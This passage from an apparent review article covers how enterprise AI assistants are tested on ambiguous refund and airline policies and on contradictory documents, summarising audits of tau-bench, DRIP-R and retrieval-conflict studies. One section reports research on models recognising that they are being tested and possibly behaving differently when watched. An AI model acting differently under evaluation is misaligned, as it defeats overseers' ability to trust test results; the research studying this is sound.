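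A simulator can generate some of the mess that synthetic records otherwise lack. *OrgForge* includes off-topic chat and leaves about 15% of customers' emails unanswered. Staff leave during the simulation and take undocumented knowledge with them, and in the main 60-day run, one employee had left 639 days before it began. About 70% of the decisions made in video meetings appear only in the transcript. The log records each of these gaps, so testers can ask about them and grade the answers.

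Unwritten knowledge is harder to simulate. *WinSyn* points out that some of what a reader needs to know is in people's heads or in unrecorded conversations. Even written messages depend on shared understanding. A reply of "sounds good", for example, can commit someone to a task. *WinSyn* does not try to reproduce such implied meaning, or a company's own jargon and culture. At Davis's shop, staff might always refund a dripping lid because an experienced colleague once told them to. An assistant that searches the documents can't find that rule, and a simulation built only from documents wouldn't show that the rule was missing.

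### Models that recognise a test

Artificial-looking records may also affect how a model behaves, because models sometimes recognise that they are in a test. In an automated safety assessment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts, especially when the scenario was strange (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic still considered the model safe but concluded that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal signals of all six models it covers differ between test prompts and prompts from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared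 with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best. But the models were asked directly, so this doesn't show that they would notice a test unprompted or behave differently if they did.

Li and colleagues note that if a model does behave differently, it might behave well because someone is watching, making the test score too high, or badly because its actions have no real consequences, making the score too low. One of their questions is whether a conversation seems to have arisen naturally, with spontaneous phrasing and an informal tone. It was among the most effective questions for four of the six models for which they published a selection. Chat threads that always stay on topic and customers with numbered names could therefore reveal that an office is simulated. This is an inference, since the transcripts came from chats and coding sessions rather than company archives,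 and Li and colleagues did not test whether more natural records make a model less likely to recognise a test.

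## Policy ambiguity: when the rules allow more than one decision

Mei Davis's refund depends on whether a water bottle with a leaking lid counts as not working under the refund policy. The policy is ambiguous because two careful employees could agree on every fact and still defend different decisions. A test that accepts only one answer per task will pass one employee's decision and fail the other's.

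A failed run can also have other causes, which need other remedies. If a fact is missing, such as whether Davis closed the lid properly, the assistant should ask her. Some questions are hard but have one right answer, such as the original τ-bench question of whether a return or an exchange saves Davis more. A better model would make fewer mistakes on these. The gold answer can also be wrong. If it listed a refund of $64.04 for a $54.04 bottle, no reading of the policy would support it, and it should be corrected. None of these remedies settles whether a dripping lid is a minor defect, which someone at the shop has to decide. Disagreement between separate records, such as a help page and a staff notice, is a different problem, because one of the records may be out of date.

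Disagreement among people who have the same facts is a practical sign of ambiguity. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn it into a number. Several raters judge whether a policy allows a particular action. If p is their average verdict, from 0 for "forbidden" to 1 for "allowed", the disagreement in that case is

4 × p × (1 − p)

A case's ambiguity score is 0 when all employees agree and 1 when their verdicts split evenly. If six out of ten employees would refund Davis, the score is 0.96, and if nine would, it is 0.36. A policy's ambiguity is the average score over a set of cases. A high score doesn't prove that the policy is ambiguous, since employees may also split on a hard case because some of them make mistakes, so the shop should also ask for their reasons. It should ask real employees rather than language models. When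 Dong and colleagues replaced human raters with language models playing different characters, the models' ranking of 20 university speech policies correlated at only 0.48 with the human ranking.

### How staff deal with unclear rules

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic account of how employees handle such rules. It describes teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who have to apply general rules to individual people with too little time and often with conflicting aims. They can't avoid using discretion, and they develop routines to get through the work. Lipsky argued that their decisions, added together, become the policy the public actually gets. By the same reasoning, if most of the staff at Davis's shop give refunds for dripping lids, then refunding them is the shop's policy in practice, regardless of what the written policy was intended to mean.

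*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) draws on this research to list safeguards that human organisations have and AI assistants may lack: discretion for frontline staff, precedent, escalation and audits. An employee who is unsure about the lid can ask how a colleague handled the last such case, which helps the shop treat similar customers alike. She can also pass the case to a supervisor.

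Much of this precedent is unwritten. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, cite a study of photocopier technicians who diagnosed faults using stories about earlier repairs, stories that the official documentation left out. They argue that companies usually give an AI system the rule for normal cases but not the incidents in which the rule failed. For example, a company might tell its assistant to show sympathy before discussing a solution, but not mention the customer who only wanted to know her refund amount and became angrier with each apology.

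Some ambiguity is useful. Richard Matland's article *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995) sorts public policies by how ambiguous they are and how much conflict they cause. Where both are low, success depends mainly on having enough resources. Where a policy is ambiguous but causes little conflict, the outcome depends on local conditions, and practice varies between places. Matland calls this experimental implementation, and the variation is valuable if the organisation learns from it. Two branches of the shop could treat dripping lids differently for a few months and compare the cost of refunds with the number of customers who come back. Where ambiguity and conflict are both high, the outcome depends on which local group is strongest, which is worse for a refund desk.

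A loosely worded rule can also cover situations that its writers did not foresee, such as a defect in a product that the shop doesn't sell yet. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu note in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) that management researchers have made similar arguments. There is less evidence for another supposed benefit, that vague wording helps opponents agree. Dong and colleagues looked at four public consultations and found that more ambiguous proposals did not win more support across opposing groups, although the study used simulated raters to measure ambiguity.

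### An audit of τ²-bench

Yao and colleagues removed ambiguity from the simulated customers' instructions in τ-bench but did not address ambiguity in the policies. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Cao, who works at the travel-technology company Amadeus, found 17 "loopholes", places where the policy's wording would let a capable agent defend two or more different decisions.

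In the first stage of the audit, Cao went through the policies clause by clause, with some help from AI tools, before looking at any results. Cao checked whether each clause covered the situation, dealt with edge cases, combined clearly with other clauses, and depended on anything unstated. In the second stage, Cao examined failed runs. A task counted as affected if the assistant had relied on a clause, the clause was ambiguous or incomplete, and a competent human agent could have defended the same decision. The first stage found all 17 loopholes, and the second confirmed that five of them had affected results.

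Cao sorts loopholes into five kinds. The counts below cover both policies.

| Kind | What is unclear | Example from the airline policy | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The policy doesn't cover the situation at all | Can a customer cancel and rebook when she can't change her flight? | 4 |
| Silent on an edge case | A clause covers the topic but not this variant of it | Does a delayed customer who keeps her booking get compensation? | 6 |
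| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules point to different decisions | Does a "health or weather" condition limit cancellation or only the refund? | 0 |
| Implicit precondition | A rule depends on an undefined idea | When do the "last 24 hours" begin? | 4 |
| Compositional ambiguity | Each rule is clear, but not whether a customer can use one after the other | Can she upgrade her cabin and then change her flight? | 3 |

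Cao counted no tasks under conflicting clauses because the only candidate had a gold answer that no reading of the policy supported. Cao classed that as a wrong answer instead of a loophole.

The cabin upgrade is the best-known case. Ivan Rossi has a basic-economy booking from Newark to Los Angeles with a stop in Miami, and he wants a nonstop flight on the same day. The policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights, but it lets customers with any booking change cabin "without changing the flights". The assistant could therefore upgrade Rossi to economy on his existing flights and then change them, since economy bookings allow that. Each step complies with a written rule, but the policy leaves open whether a booking that began as basic economy keeps its restrictions after an upgrade.

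The gold answer for Rossi treats an upgrade followed by a change of flight as valid. All three models that Cao studied identified this option but differed on whether the policy permits it, and only one of twelve runs passed. In three others, the assistant combined the upgrade and the new flight in a single call and failed, although the result was the same. In another task, a customer with a family emergency asks for a refund and then for a later flight. The gold answer there is to refuse, and two of the models each failed a run in which they tried the upgrade route.

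Claude Opus 4.5 found the same solution and lost marks for it. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's announcement of the model, which called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". An airline might disagree if it sells basic economy tickets cheaply because buyers can't change their flights.

### What the audit's results support

Three models released in 2025 each attempted all 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times, for 1,968 runs in total. Seven airline tasks were affected.

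| Model | Success on the 7 affected airline tasks | Success on the other 43 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% | 5.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 35.7% | 40.7% | 5.0 |
| Average | 37% | 51% | 14 |

The models were also less consistent on the affected tasks. For each model and task, Cao calculated the variance of the four results, which is 0 if they all agree and 0.25 if two runs pass and two fail. The variance averaged 0.110 on the affected tasks and 0.068 on the others, a ratio of 1.62.

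The seven tasks might simply be harder than the rest. Cao's main argument against this is that the strongest model lost the most, whereas extra difficulty should hurt weaker models more. This is suggestive, but seven tasks are very few, and the size of the penalty depends heavily on two of them.

Both cases concern compensation for delays. The airline can offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". This phrase can be read strictly, as requiring the customer to change or cancel first, or leniently, as only describing the usual order of events. The gold answers follow the lenient reading, but GPT-5 followed the strict one and withheld the certificate in seven of its eight runs. In the eighth, it changed the customer's flights to meet the supposed condition and then issued the correct amount, $150, but failed because of the flight change.

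If the test's authors had chosen the strict reading, and those seven runs were otherwise correct, GPT-5 would have passed 16 of its 28 runs on the affected tasks instead of nine. Its penalty would have been about 7 points instead of 32. This supports Cao's view that scores depend on which reading the authors preferred, but it also makes the 32.4-point figure a poor guide to how much ambiguity lowers scores elsewhere.

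Two other features of the audit probably exaggerate the difference. Cao confirmed loopholes only on tasks with at least one failed run, so any task that every model always passed went into the comparison group. Some failures on the affected tasks also had nothing to do with ambiguity. For instance, seven of Kimi's 16 failed runs ended early because of tool errors or missing data.

Other researchers also disagree about the compensation clause. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned version of the original airline test lists certificates issued without the required preconditions among the wrong gold answers. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), from Google Cloud, instead assumes that the airline means to compensate delayed customers whether or not they change their plans. When experts disagree like this, it is a matter of judgement whether the rule is ambiguous or the gold answer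 is wrong.

The audit found two ambiguities in the retail policy, but neither affected a retail task. One is whether a customer can cancel an order after changing the items in it. This never comes up in a run because changing the items gives the order a new status, and the software then rejects any further action. The airline's software is less strict, and the airline policy warns that the tools do not check who qualifies for cancellation or compensation. Cao suggests that ambiguity affects scores when a policy is too complex for the software to enforce. The audit can't separate the effect of complexity from that of weak enforcement, because it covers only two policies and the simpler one is also better enforced.

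If Cao is right, a simulation with stricter software than the real workplace has would hide the effect of ambiguous rules. Employees at Davis's shop may be able to refund any item with one click. If so, the software won't determine what they do about a dripping lid.

In 2026 Sierra released a revised version, τ³-bench, which changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven on Cao's list, but left the policies unchanged. In the revised version, two tasks that depend on the same clause have opposite gold answers. Rossi now asks for an upgrade followed by a change of flight, and the assistant should comply. The customer with the family emergency now rejects any upgrade, and the assistant should refuse the change.

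The two answers are compatible because a rule that permits the route only when the customer asks for it would produce both. Cao proposes adding this rule to the policy, but the current version doesn't give it to the assistant. Anyone writing a new task in which the customer neither requests nor rejects an upgrade would face the same question again.

### A test built on Amazon's return policy

The τ²-bench policies were short texts written for a test, and real ones can be harder to apply. Borkakoty and colleagues, two of whom work at Amazon, based DRIP-R on Amazon's published return policy. The policy requires most returned products to be in original or unused condition but doesn't define "unused". In one task, a customer wants to return headphones that she opened and tried for about two hours.

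A language model searched the policy for ambiguities, and two experts checked what it found. Another model then wrote 500 return requests that depended on these ambiguities, and the researchers selected 40. They paired each request with ten simulated customers of different personalities, for a total of 400 scenarios. The assistant can choose a full or partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal or escalation to a person, and the customer can also give up. No outcome counts as the correct one.

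Four models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B) handled every scenario. All four chose the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios, and each chose a different one in 13.3%.

The 4.2% looks dramatic partly because it requires all four models to agree. If four models each chose between a refund and a replacement by tossing a coin, any two would agree half the time, but all four would agree only one time in eight. The fair comparison for agreement between two runs of a single model is therefore agreement between two models, not the 4.2%.

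For that comparison, Borkakoty and colleagues ran each model three times on 98 scenarios. Two runs of the same model agreed 44.7% of the time on average, ranging from 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 69.5% for GPT-4.1. Pairs of models from different laboratories agreed 26.7% of the time on average, only slightly less often than two runs of gpt-oss-120b. Decisions therefore varied more between models than between runs of the same model, but rerunning a model often changed its decision too.

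These rates don't apply to ordinary returns, because the researchers chose tasks partly for their varying answers. One model had reached different outcomes on 35 of the 40 tasks they kept when it attempted each three times. The simulated customer also words things differently in each run, which can change the result. Some disagreements are about how outcomes are labeled. In a smaller airline version of the test, GPT-5 gave varying outcomes in 46 of 100 scenarios, but in only 23 after the researchers merged labels with nearly the same meaning.

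Human annotators also disagreed. For ten of the tasks, they read the policy and marked every outcome that a service agent might plausibly choose, without seeing what the models had done. They marked an average of 4.1 outcomes per task and disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten tasks. This is good evidence that the tasks are ambiguous. However, the annotators were not shop staff, who might have agreed more because they share habits and precedents.

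When a policy allows more than one decision, other parts of the instructions can determine which one the assistant makes. The researchers gave the assistants different personalities, and in all four models the "very helpful" version refused fewer refunds than the "direct" one. A company that asks its assistant to be warmer may loosen its refund policy without meaning to.

### Whether to rewrite the rules instead

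An organisation could try to remove the need to test its assistant on ambiguous cases by rewriting its unclear rules. There is good evidence that clearer instructions help. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the upgrade route when the policy stated that it was intended to block every way of changing the flights. In DRIP-R, adding a definite rule for each ambiguity raised the assistants' policy adherence by 0.26 on a five-point scale, as graded by an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's output).

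Ozturk Birim and colleagues found a larger effect in management decisions. They wrote 30 business scenarios, each with three planted ambiguities, such as an order to achieve "broad market adoption" without a definition of it. Three management experts answered clarifying questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then made a decision with none, two or all three of the ambiguities resolved. An LLM judge scored the decisions from 1 to 5. The average score for keeping to the task's constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53 when all three ambiguities were resolved. Some of that gain is unsurprising, since a constraint is easier to meet when it is spelled out.

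Scores for how actionable the advice was did not differ significantly between advice based on guesses and advice based on clear instructions, so a manager can't rely on the assistant's tone to warn her that a question was ambiguous. This finding is tentative because the judge's actionability scores matched those of practising managers less well than its other scores did.

In the same study, four models identified between 83% and 96% of the planted ambiguities, so they might help a company find unclear rules before customers do. But the researchers had told the models how many ambiguities each task contained, which nobody would know for a real policy.

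Before anyone can rewrite the rules, someone has to notice the problem. Twelve of Cao's 17 loopholes had no confirmed effect on any task, so a team that looked only at failed runs would have missed them. Someone also has to know what the organisation wants. Choi and colleagues tested how far an assistant can work this out from corrections before launch. They collected τ-bench tasks that leading models kept failing because the written policy did not match the gold answer. They treated the gold answer as the company's real intention and wrote three new variants of each task, 30 in all. After each attempt, the assistant received the kind of feedback a developer might give. A second model used the feedback to write or revise notes on applying the policy, which the assistant could consult in later tasks.

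On the airline variants, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 1% of the time without notes, 74% with them, and 90% with the researchers' own clarification of the policy, which they call a human oracle. The notes therefore closed 82% of the gap between the lowest and highest scores. The improvement is less consistent across repeated attempts. If all four attempts at a task have to succeed, the three scores are 0%, 48% and 87%, and the notes close only about 55% of the gap.

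The notes also depended on good explanations from a person who knew the intended rule. When the feedback was only "pass" or "fail", the assistant succeeded 31% of the time and never succeeded four times out of four.

Some of the "policy gaps" in this test go beyond ambiguity. In one, insured customers get a refund under the written rule if they cancel for health or weather reasons, but under the gold answer a customer with a different reason gets one too. Cao also considers this gold answer wrong. The correction after feedback on that task went too far. The assistant's notes then covered other reasons too, and it allowed a voluntary cancellation that it should have refused. It needed further feedback to distinguish unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones.

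The objection is right about questions that come up often. If the shop gets a dripping lid every week, it should decide what to do and write it down. For rare cases, a detailed rule may take more work to write and maintain than it saves, and the shop may prefer to leave them to its staff. Even a clear rulebook needs interpretation. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which different models applying the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time. A second model that checks the first for compliance has to interpret the same words. Until the shop rewrites a rule, its assistant will work with the old one, so a test that uses only the improved wording tends to overstate how well the assistant does.

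### Scoring more than one acceptable decision

Cao recommends that test designers accept several outcomes where a policy is truly unclear, and report the scores for those tasks separately. Davis's shop could build such a test by giving several experienced employees the same case file and asking each to decide independently and explain why. If they all choose a refund, the task keeps a single gold answer. If some choose a refund and others a new lid, and their manager finds both decisions defensible, the grader accepts either. An assistant that refunds the wrong amount or skips the identity check still fails, because no reading of the policy allows either mistake.

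The list of accepted outcomes should be short. The DRIP-R annotators found an average of 4.1 outcomes plausible, out of at most seven. If a test accepted every plausible outcome, an assistant that chose at random would pass more than half the time.

Accepting several outcomes can also hide inconsistency. Suppose an assistant receives identical complaints about dripping lids and refunds half the customers but sends the other half new lids. Every run passes, so its pass^4 is 100%, yet any two of its decisions agree only half the time. The shop should measure how often repeated runs agree, as DRIP-R does, as well as how often they pass.

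A test can also reward the assistant for passing an ambiguous case to an employee. The points have to make escalation worthwhile in doubtful cases without making it the best choice every time. Suppose that a decision the manager would approve earns 1 point, one she would reject loses 3, and escalation earns nothing. If the assistant has a probability p of making an acceptable decision, then deciding earns, on average,

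p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

This expected score is above zero only if p is more than 75%, so the assistant scores better by escalating when it is less sure than that. If it escalates everything, it scores zero. Escalation also takes up an employee's time, and if the shop deducts 0.2 points for each escalation, the threshold falls to 70%. The shop should base the penalties on its own costs, since a wrongly refunded water bottle is a much smaller loss than a wrongly approved insurance claim.

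The credit should also depend on what information the assistant passes on when it escalates a case. Li and Zhao criticise instructions such as "complex cases go to a human" for leaving open what the human should decide. In a good escalation of Davis's case, the assistant would report that the lid drips even when closed properly, that the bottle otherwise works, and that the policy doesn't specify whether this is a minor defect. The employee then has one question to answer, and the shop can record the answer as a precedent for the next leaking lid.

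## Contradictory documents

A shop's help page gives Mei Davis 30 days to return a water bottle, while a staff notice gives her 14. Both texts are clear, so they don't need rewording the way two conflicting clauses in one policy would. The assistant has to work out why they differ before it answers her, because the right response depends on the reason.

### Two versions of a travel policy

Suppose an employee asks how much she can spend on a hotel, and the search returns two versions of her company's travel policy. The 2024 version allows $180 a night and the 2026 version allows $150. There are at least five possible explanations.

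| Explanation | Details | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Superseded version | The 2026 version replaces the 2024 one. | Use the newer limit, $150. |
| Error | Someone mistyped the limit in one version. | Ignore the wrong figure if other records expose it. Otherwise ask the policy's owner. |
| Differing scope | The 2024 version still covers trips abroad, and the 2026 version covers domestic ones. | Report both limits, or ask where she is going. |
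| Differing opinion | The finance department thinks $150 buys a decent room, and the sales department disagrees. | Report both views if she asks whether $150 is enough. |
| No real conflict | The $150 excludes a 20% hotel tax and the $180 includes it. | Give one limit and mention the tax. |

If both versions are official and nobody has ever chosen between them, the assistant should also ask the owner. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) uses deliberately unresolvable conflicts and reports that many earlier tests instead expect the model to recover a single answer.

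A rule such as "use the newest document" works when a new version replaces an old one but can fail in other cases. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a synthetic test with 60 policy topics, such as parental leave and expense limits. For 18 of them, the archive also contains a chat "rumor" that is at most ten days old and gives a wrong value. An assistant that always relied on the latest message would repeat the rumor.

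### Scores by type of conflict

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues at Google, 2025) presents a test that sorts search results into five categories, each with an expected behaviour. If the sources conflict because some are outdated, the model should prefer the most recent information. If a source is wrong, which the paper calls misinformation, the model should disregard it. The model should combine "complementary" answers, which can all be true at once, and summarise conflicting opinions or research findings neutrally. If there is no conflict, it should answer directly. For a question about when the Titanic set sail, for example, a page that says it set sail on 10 April 1912 doesn't conflict with one that says it anchored in Ireland on 11 April, because only the first answers the question.

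None of the five expected behaviors is to ask someone. That makes sense for web searches, because the web has no owner to ask, but an employee who found two contradictory travel policies would often ask someone which one applies.

The test has 458 questions from earlier datasets, with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators with linguistic training independently labelled the type of conflict for each question and settled their disagreements by discussion, and a third expert reviewed the result. They found no conflict in 161 cases, complementary answers in 115, conflicting opinions in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in five. The web pages are real, but Cattan and colleagues chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so these numbers don't show how common each type is.

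The table shows the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, in its "thinking" mode, that followed the expected behavior. With the plain prompt, the model received only the question and the search results. In the next column, it first predicted the type of conflict and then used that prediction to answer. In the last column, it received the annotators' label for the type of conflict.

| Type of conflict | Plain prompt | Type predicted | Type supplied |
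|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

On contested questions, the model's unsuccessful answers gave only one side or strongly favored one. On questions with one correct answer, it often hedged or listed several possibilities. These scores measure how the model handled the conflict, not whether it got the facts right. With the plain prompt, 90.8% of its answers to questions with one correct answer included that answer.

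The paper appeared in June 2025, and its models, which also include GPT-4o, are now well behind the best. In October 2026, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues reused the same questions in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, setting aside 52 for development and testing on the other 406. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the type of conflict correctly in 70.0% of cases, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the task is still difficult.

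To test the answers themselves, Khatri and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking mode. On conflicting opinions, it followed the expected behavior 82.4% of the time with the plain prompt and 97.1% when told the type of conflict. Across all types, the plain prompt scored 87.9%, although Cattan and colleagues reported 65.7% for the same model and mode. Google may have changed the model since then, but Khatri and colleagues also note that their LLM judge was more lenient. The 36.2% therefore probably depends partly on the judge used.

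Supplying the correct type still helped under both judges that Khatri and colleagues tried, by 7.4 and 5.7 points. Part of that gain is unsurprising, because the model also received a description of the expected behavior. Letting the model use its own predicted type helped according to one judge but not the other. Neither study tested how a newer model words its answers.

Khatri and colleagues also removed the publication dates from the search results, but this did not significantly change how well any of 12 systems named the type of contradiction. The systems seem to recognise outdated pages from their content, such as the phrases "as of" or "former". This could be a problem in an office, where an old travel policy usually reads as if it were still in force.

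### Planted and natural conflicts

EnterpriseRAG-Bench has 20 questions about conflicting documents in its simulated archive. Sun and colleagues wrote these questions using near-copies of documents they had planted there. GPT-5.4 answered 18 correctly (90%) with keyword search, 12 (60%) with vector search, and 16 (80%) when an agent explored the files with shell commands. Because there are so few questions, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 70% to 97% for keyword search and from about 39% to 78% for vector search.

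Much of the difference between the three probably comes from the search. Keyword search found 82.5% of the documents needed for these questions, and vector search only 55%. If the search returns only the older document, the model has no sign that a newer one exists.

Planted conflicts may be easier than natural ones, since Sun and colleagues' questions all concern a newer document that supersedes an older one, so the right response is always the same and the archive always contains the answer. But comparing the 90% with the 36.2% can't show this, because the two tests differ in almost every other way. The 90% is for correct facts, and the 36.2% is for a balanced presentation of opinions. The models are also different, and the one that scored 90% had to search half a million company documents, while the other answered from Google results. On conflicts caused by outdated information, the closest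 match to Sun and colleagues' questions, Gemini scored 74.2% with the plain prompt (including the few misinformation questions), which is inside the confidence interval for the 90%.

Planted conflicts can also be very hard for models to resolve. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRQA, a test of 568 questions about facts invented for company scenarios. Each question comes with one correct document and several others that are outdated, wrong or irrelevant. Three small models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, read five documents per question and answered 11% to 18% correctly. Choosing a document at random would find the right one 20% of the time.

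Part of that difficulty is artificial. DRQA withholds each document's date, and the outdated documents describe old figures as current. The wrong documents contain only faint signs of doubt, such as "pretty sure" or "last I heard". An employee with the same five files would normally see their dates. The difficulty of a planted conflict therefore depends heavily on which clues its designer leaves in.

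A fair comparison would use one company's archive. Staff would collect real conflicts they had already resolved, and researchers would plant others of the same types, with similar subjects and wording. The same assistant would answer questions about both sets, once using its normal search and once with the two conflicting documents supplied, and graders would not know which conflicts were real. If the true success rates for the two sets were 90% and 75%, the researchers would need about 100 conflicts in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

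### Medicine leaflets and security reports

Two studies use real documents, although neither makes that comparison. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) turned the headings of Australian leaflets for 1,476 medicines into questions, such as how to use a drug or what its side effects are. Five language models answered from abstracts of medical papers published between 1975 and 2025, and the researchers treated the leaflets as the correct answers. For each question, they gave the models the five abstracts that were most similar to the question, most contradictory or least contradictory. A smaller language model had scored how strongly the abstracts contradicted one another.

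Javadi and colleagues report that word overlap with the leaflets fell by 18.2% on average between the most similar and the most contradictory abstracts. The figures in their table give a fall of only about 13%, from an average of 0.131 to 0.114. Contradiction accounts for little of this, since the average with the most contradictory abstracts was less than 4% below the 0.118 for the least contradictory ones. Most of the fall probably occurred because both of those sets were less relevant to the questions than the "most similar" set. The formula for choosing the "most similar" abstracts also favored newer ones.

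Word overlap is a weak measure of medical accuracy, since an answer can share most of its words with the leaflet and still give the wrong dose. The models were also small or old by current standards. The study is therefore weak evidence that contradictions in real documents make models' answers much worse. It suggests that removing old documents would not be enough to eliminate contradictions, because papers published since 2010 had high contradiction scores more often than those from before 2000.

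The other study, *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (Yavin, Zadok and colleagues, 2026), tested an assistant in a company's live systems. The researchers, who work at the security company Sola, gave it 30 tasks about problems listed in old security reports, such as a database with no automatic backups. The assistant could search the company's documents and query a current record of its systems. In every task, the current record no longer matched the report, and the assistant pointed this out in 29 of the 30.

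This is a good result for catching outdated findings, but the test included no control tasks in which the report was still accurate, so an assistant that called every report outdated would have scored 1.0. Yavin and colleagues guard against this by also checking whether the assistant retrieved the right evidence, which it usually did, but this check doesn't measure how often it would raise a false alarm. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 findings are outdated, and the assistant flags 97% of those but also 20% of the accurate ones. It would raise about 240 alarms, and fewer than 50 would be right.

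The study did include both outcomes in another set of tasks, where the assistant had to judge whether a system complied with a written policy. Half of the 32 systems complied, and the assistant scored 0.83. The tasks are too different to use this score to estimate its false alarms on old reports.

A security report is also easier to check than a returns policy. If a report says that backups are off, the assistant can look at the database. Davis's assistant has no equivalent record showing whether the returns period is 30 days or 14.

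### Checking documents when they are stored

An organisation can check for conflicts when it adds a document to the archive, rather than rely on the assistant to notice them while answering. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026) built a system that does this and checks again when someone asks a question.

When a user uploads a PDF, the software cuts it into chunks and, for each one, finds the 30 most similar chunks already in the archive. It discards those from the same file and those below a set similarity threshold. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then compares the new chunk with each remaining one. If it finds a conflict, the system holds the new chunk back and shows both texts to a person, who can keep the old one, keep the new one, keep both with a warning label, or write a replacement.

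To test the system, Zahweh and colleagues made 100 documents of five passages each, and a revised version of each document with a different answer in two passages. Of the pairs of passages that the model flagged, 95.1% were real conflicts, and it flagged 78.7% of the conflicting pairs it received. In most of the pairs it missed, the passages were identical except for one name or number. The model identified the difference but classified it as unimportant.

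The same check caught only 67.4% of 190 real contradictions between Wikipedia passages. It caught 75.2% of the explicit ones and 53.6% of those that required some reasoning. The similarity filter lost almost none of the planted conflicts but about 16% of the real ones, because their authors had worded the passages independently. The filter and the model together would have caught 59.5% of the real contradictions. This is the best sign in these studies that planted conflicts are easier to detect, although the two sets also differ in subject and style.

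Real policies also contain contradictions. *CLASH* (2026) notes that clauses can conflict over who has authority, which number applies or which procedure to follow without using opposing words. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) gives an example from a US police department, where one rule forbids narcotics officers from wearing their uniform off duty and another requires officers to wear it on extra-duty jobs. Neither rule was among the 20 passages most similar to the other.

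That department's 84 or so policy documents have nearly 20,000 sections, which makes about 195 million possible pairs. Baker and colleagues' system recognised 23 of 26 known conflicts when it was given both sections. When it had to find the conflicts itself, it caught an estimated 42% with a method based on similarity and 16 of the 26, or 62%, with a slower method. The slower method uses a cheap model to compare every section of one document with every requirement in another, and a better model to check the possible conflicts.

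These percentages are rough, since there were only 26 conflicts. They may also be too high, because Baker and colleagues improved the system using the same examples they tested it on. Language models supplied most of the labels, and people checked only the disputed ones. Still, the large gap suggests that finding two conflicting rules in a real library is harder than judging them once they are side by side.

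Superseded versions are probably easier to manage, because software can group the versions of a document as they arrive. In *GVD*, Sediqin and Thoppanahalli (2026) did this for 120 enterprise documents. Their system scored 0.97 for grouping versions and 0.94 for classifying how their rules relate, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

### Checking search results

The second check by Zahweh and colleagues runs after the search. A language model compares the top five chunks in pairs, which takes up to ten comparisons per question, and adds a warning to the answer if two of them conflict. It added a warning for 108 of 134 questions whose search results contained both versions of the relevant fact, and for 11 of 76 whose results contained no conflict.

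This check needs no reviewer and ignores conflicts that no one asks about. However, it can't detect a conflict if the search returns only one of the two documents. The check at storage doesn't have that weakness, but in the test it produced 173 cases for a person to review from 860 chunks. An ordinary archive would produce fewer, because half of the test documents were deliberate revisions.

Zahweh and colleagues also tested whether the storage check improved the answers, using 200 questions about the altered passages. An altered passage appeared in the search results for 85% of the questions without the check and 18% with it. But the share of correct answers rose only from 61.0% to 63.5%, which was not statistically significant. Even with an archive that contained no revisions, only 66.5% of the answers were correct.

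The gain was small partly because the model rarely repeated the altered facts even when it saw them. Many were implausible, and the model more often declined to answer. A believable error, such as a returns period of 14 days instead of 30, might do more harm. On the other hand, the figures assume a perfect reviewer, a program that always restored the original version. A real employee would sometimes fail to do this.

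### Which document has authority

Both checks can show that two texts disagree, but neither can identify which one the organisation endorses unless someone has recorded it. Zahweh and colleagues leave that choice to the user, while Baker and colleagues leave it to the police department's policy and legal staff. In the security study, Yavin and colleagues did not score which source the assistant relied on, because they think each company should set that preference.

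The system gives each source an authority score. The company sets a weight for each type of source, so that a signed policy can count for more than a comment on a ticket, and a language model judges how official the particular source is. The score is useful when a chat rumor contradicts a policy, but less so when two official documents disagree, because they may have similar scores and the company still has to decide which rule it wants.

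The shop's staff notice is newer than the help page and may be the current rule. But Davis read the help page when she bought the bottle, so a manager might decide to honor the 30 days. The software could have flagged the contradiction on the day someone uploaded the notice. The manager would still have had to decide how long customers like Davis should get.

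## Retrieval noise

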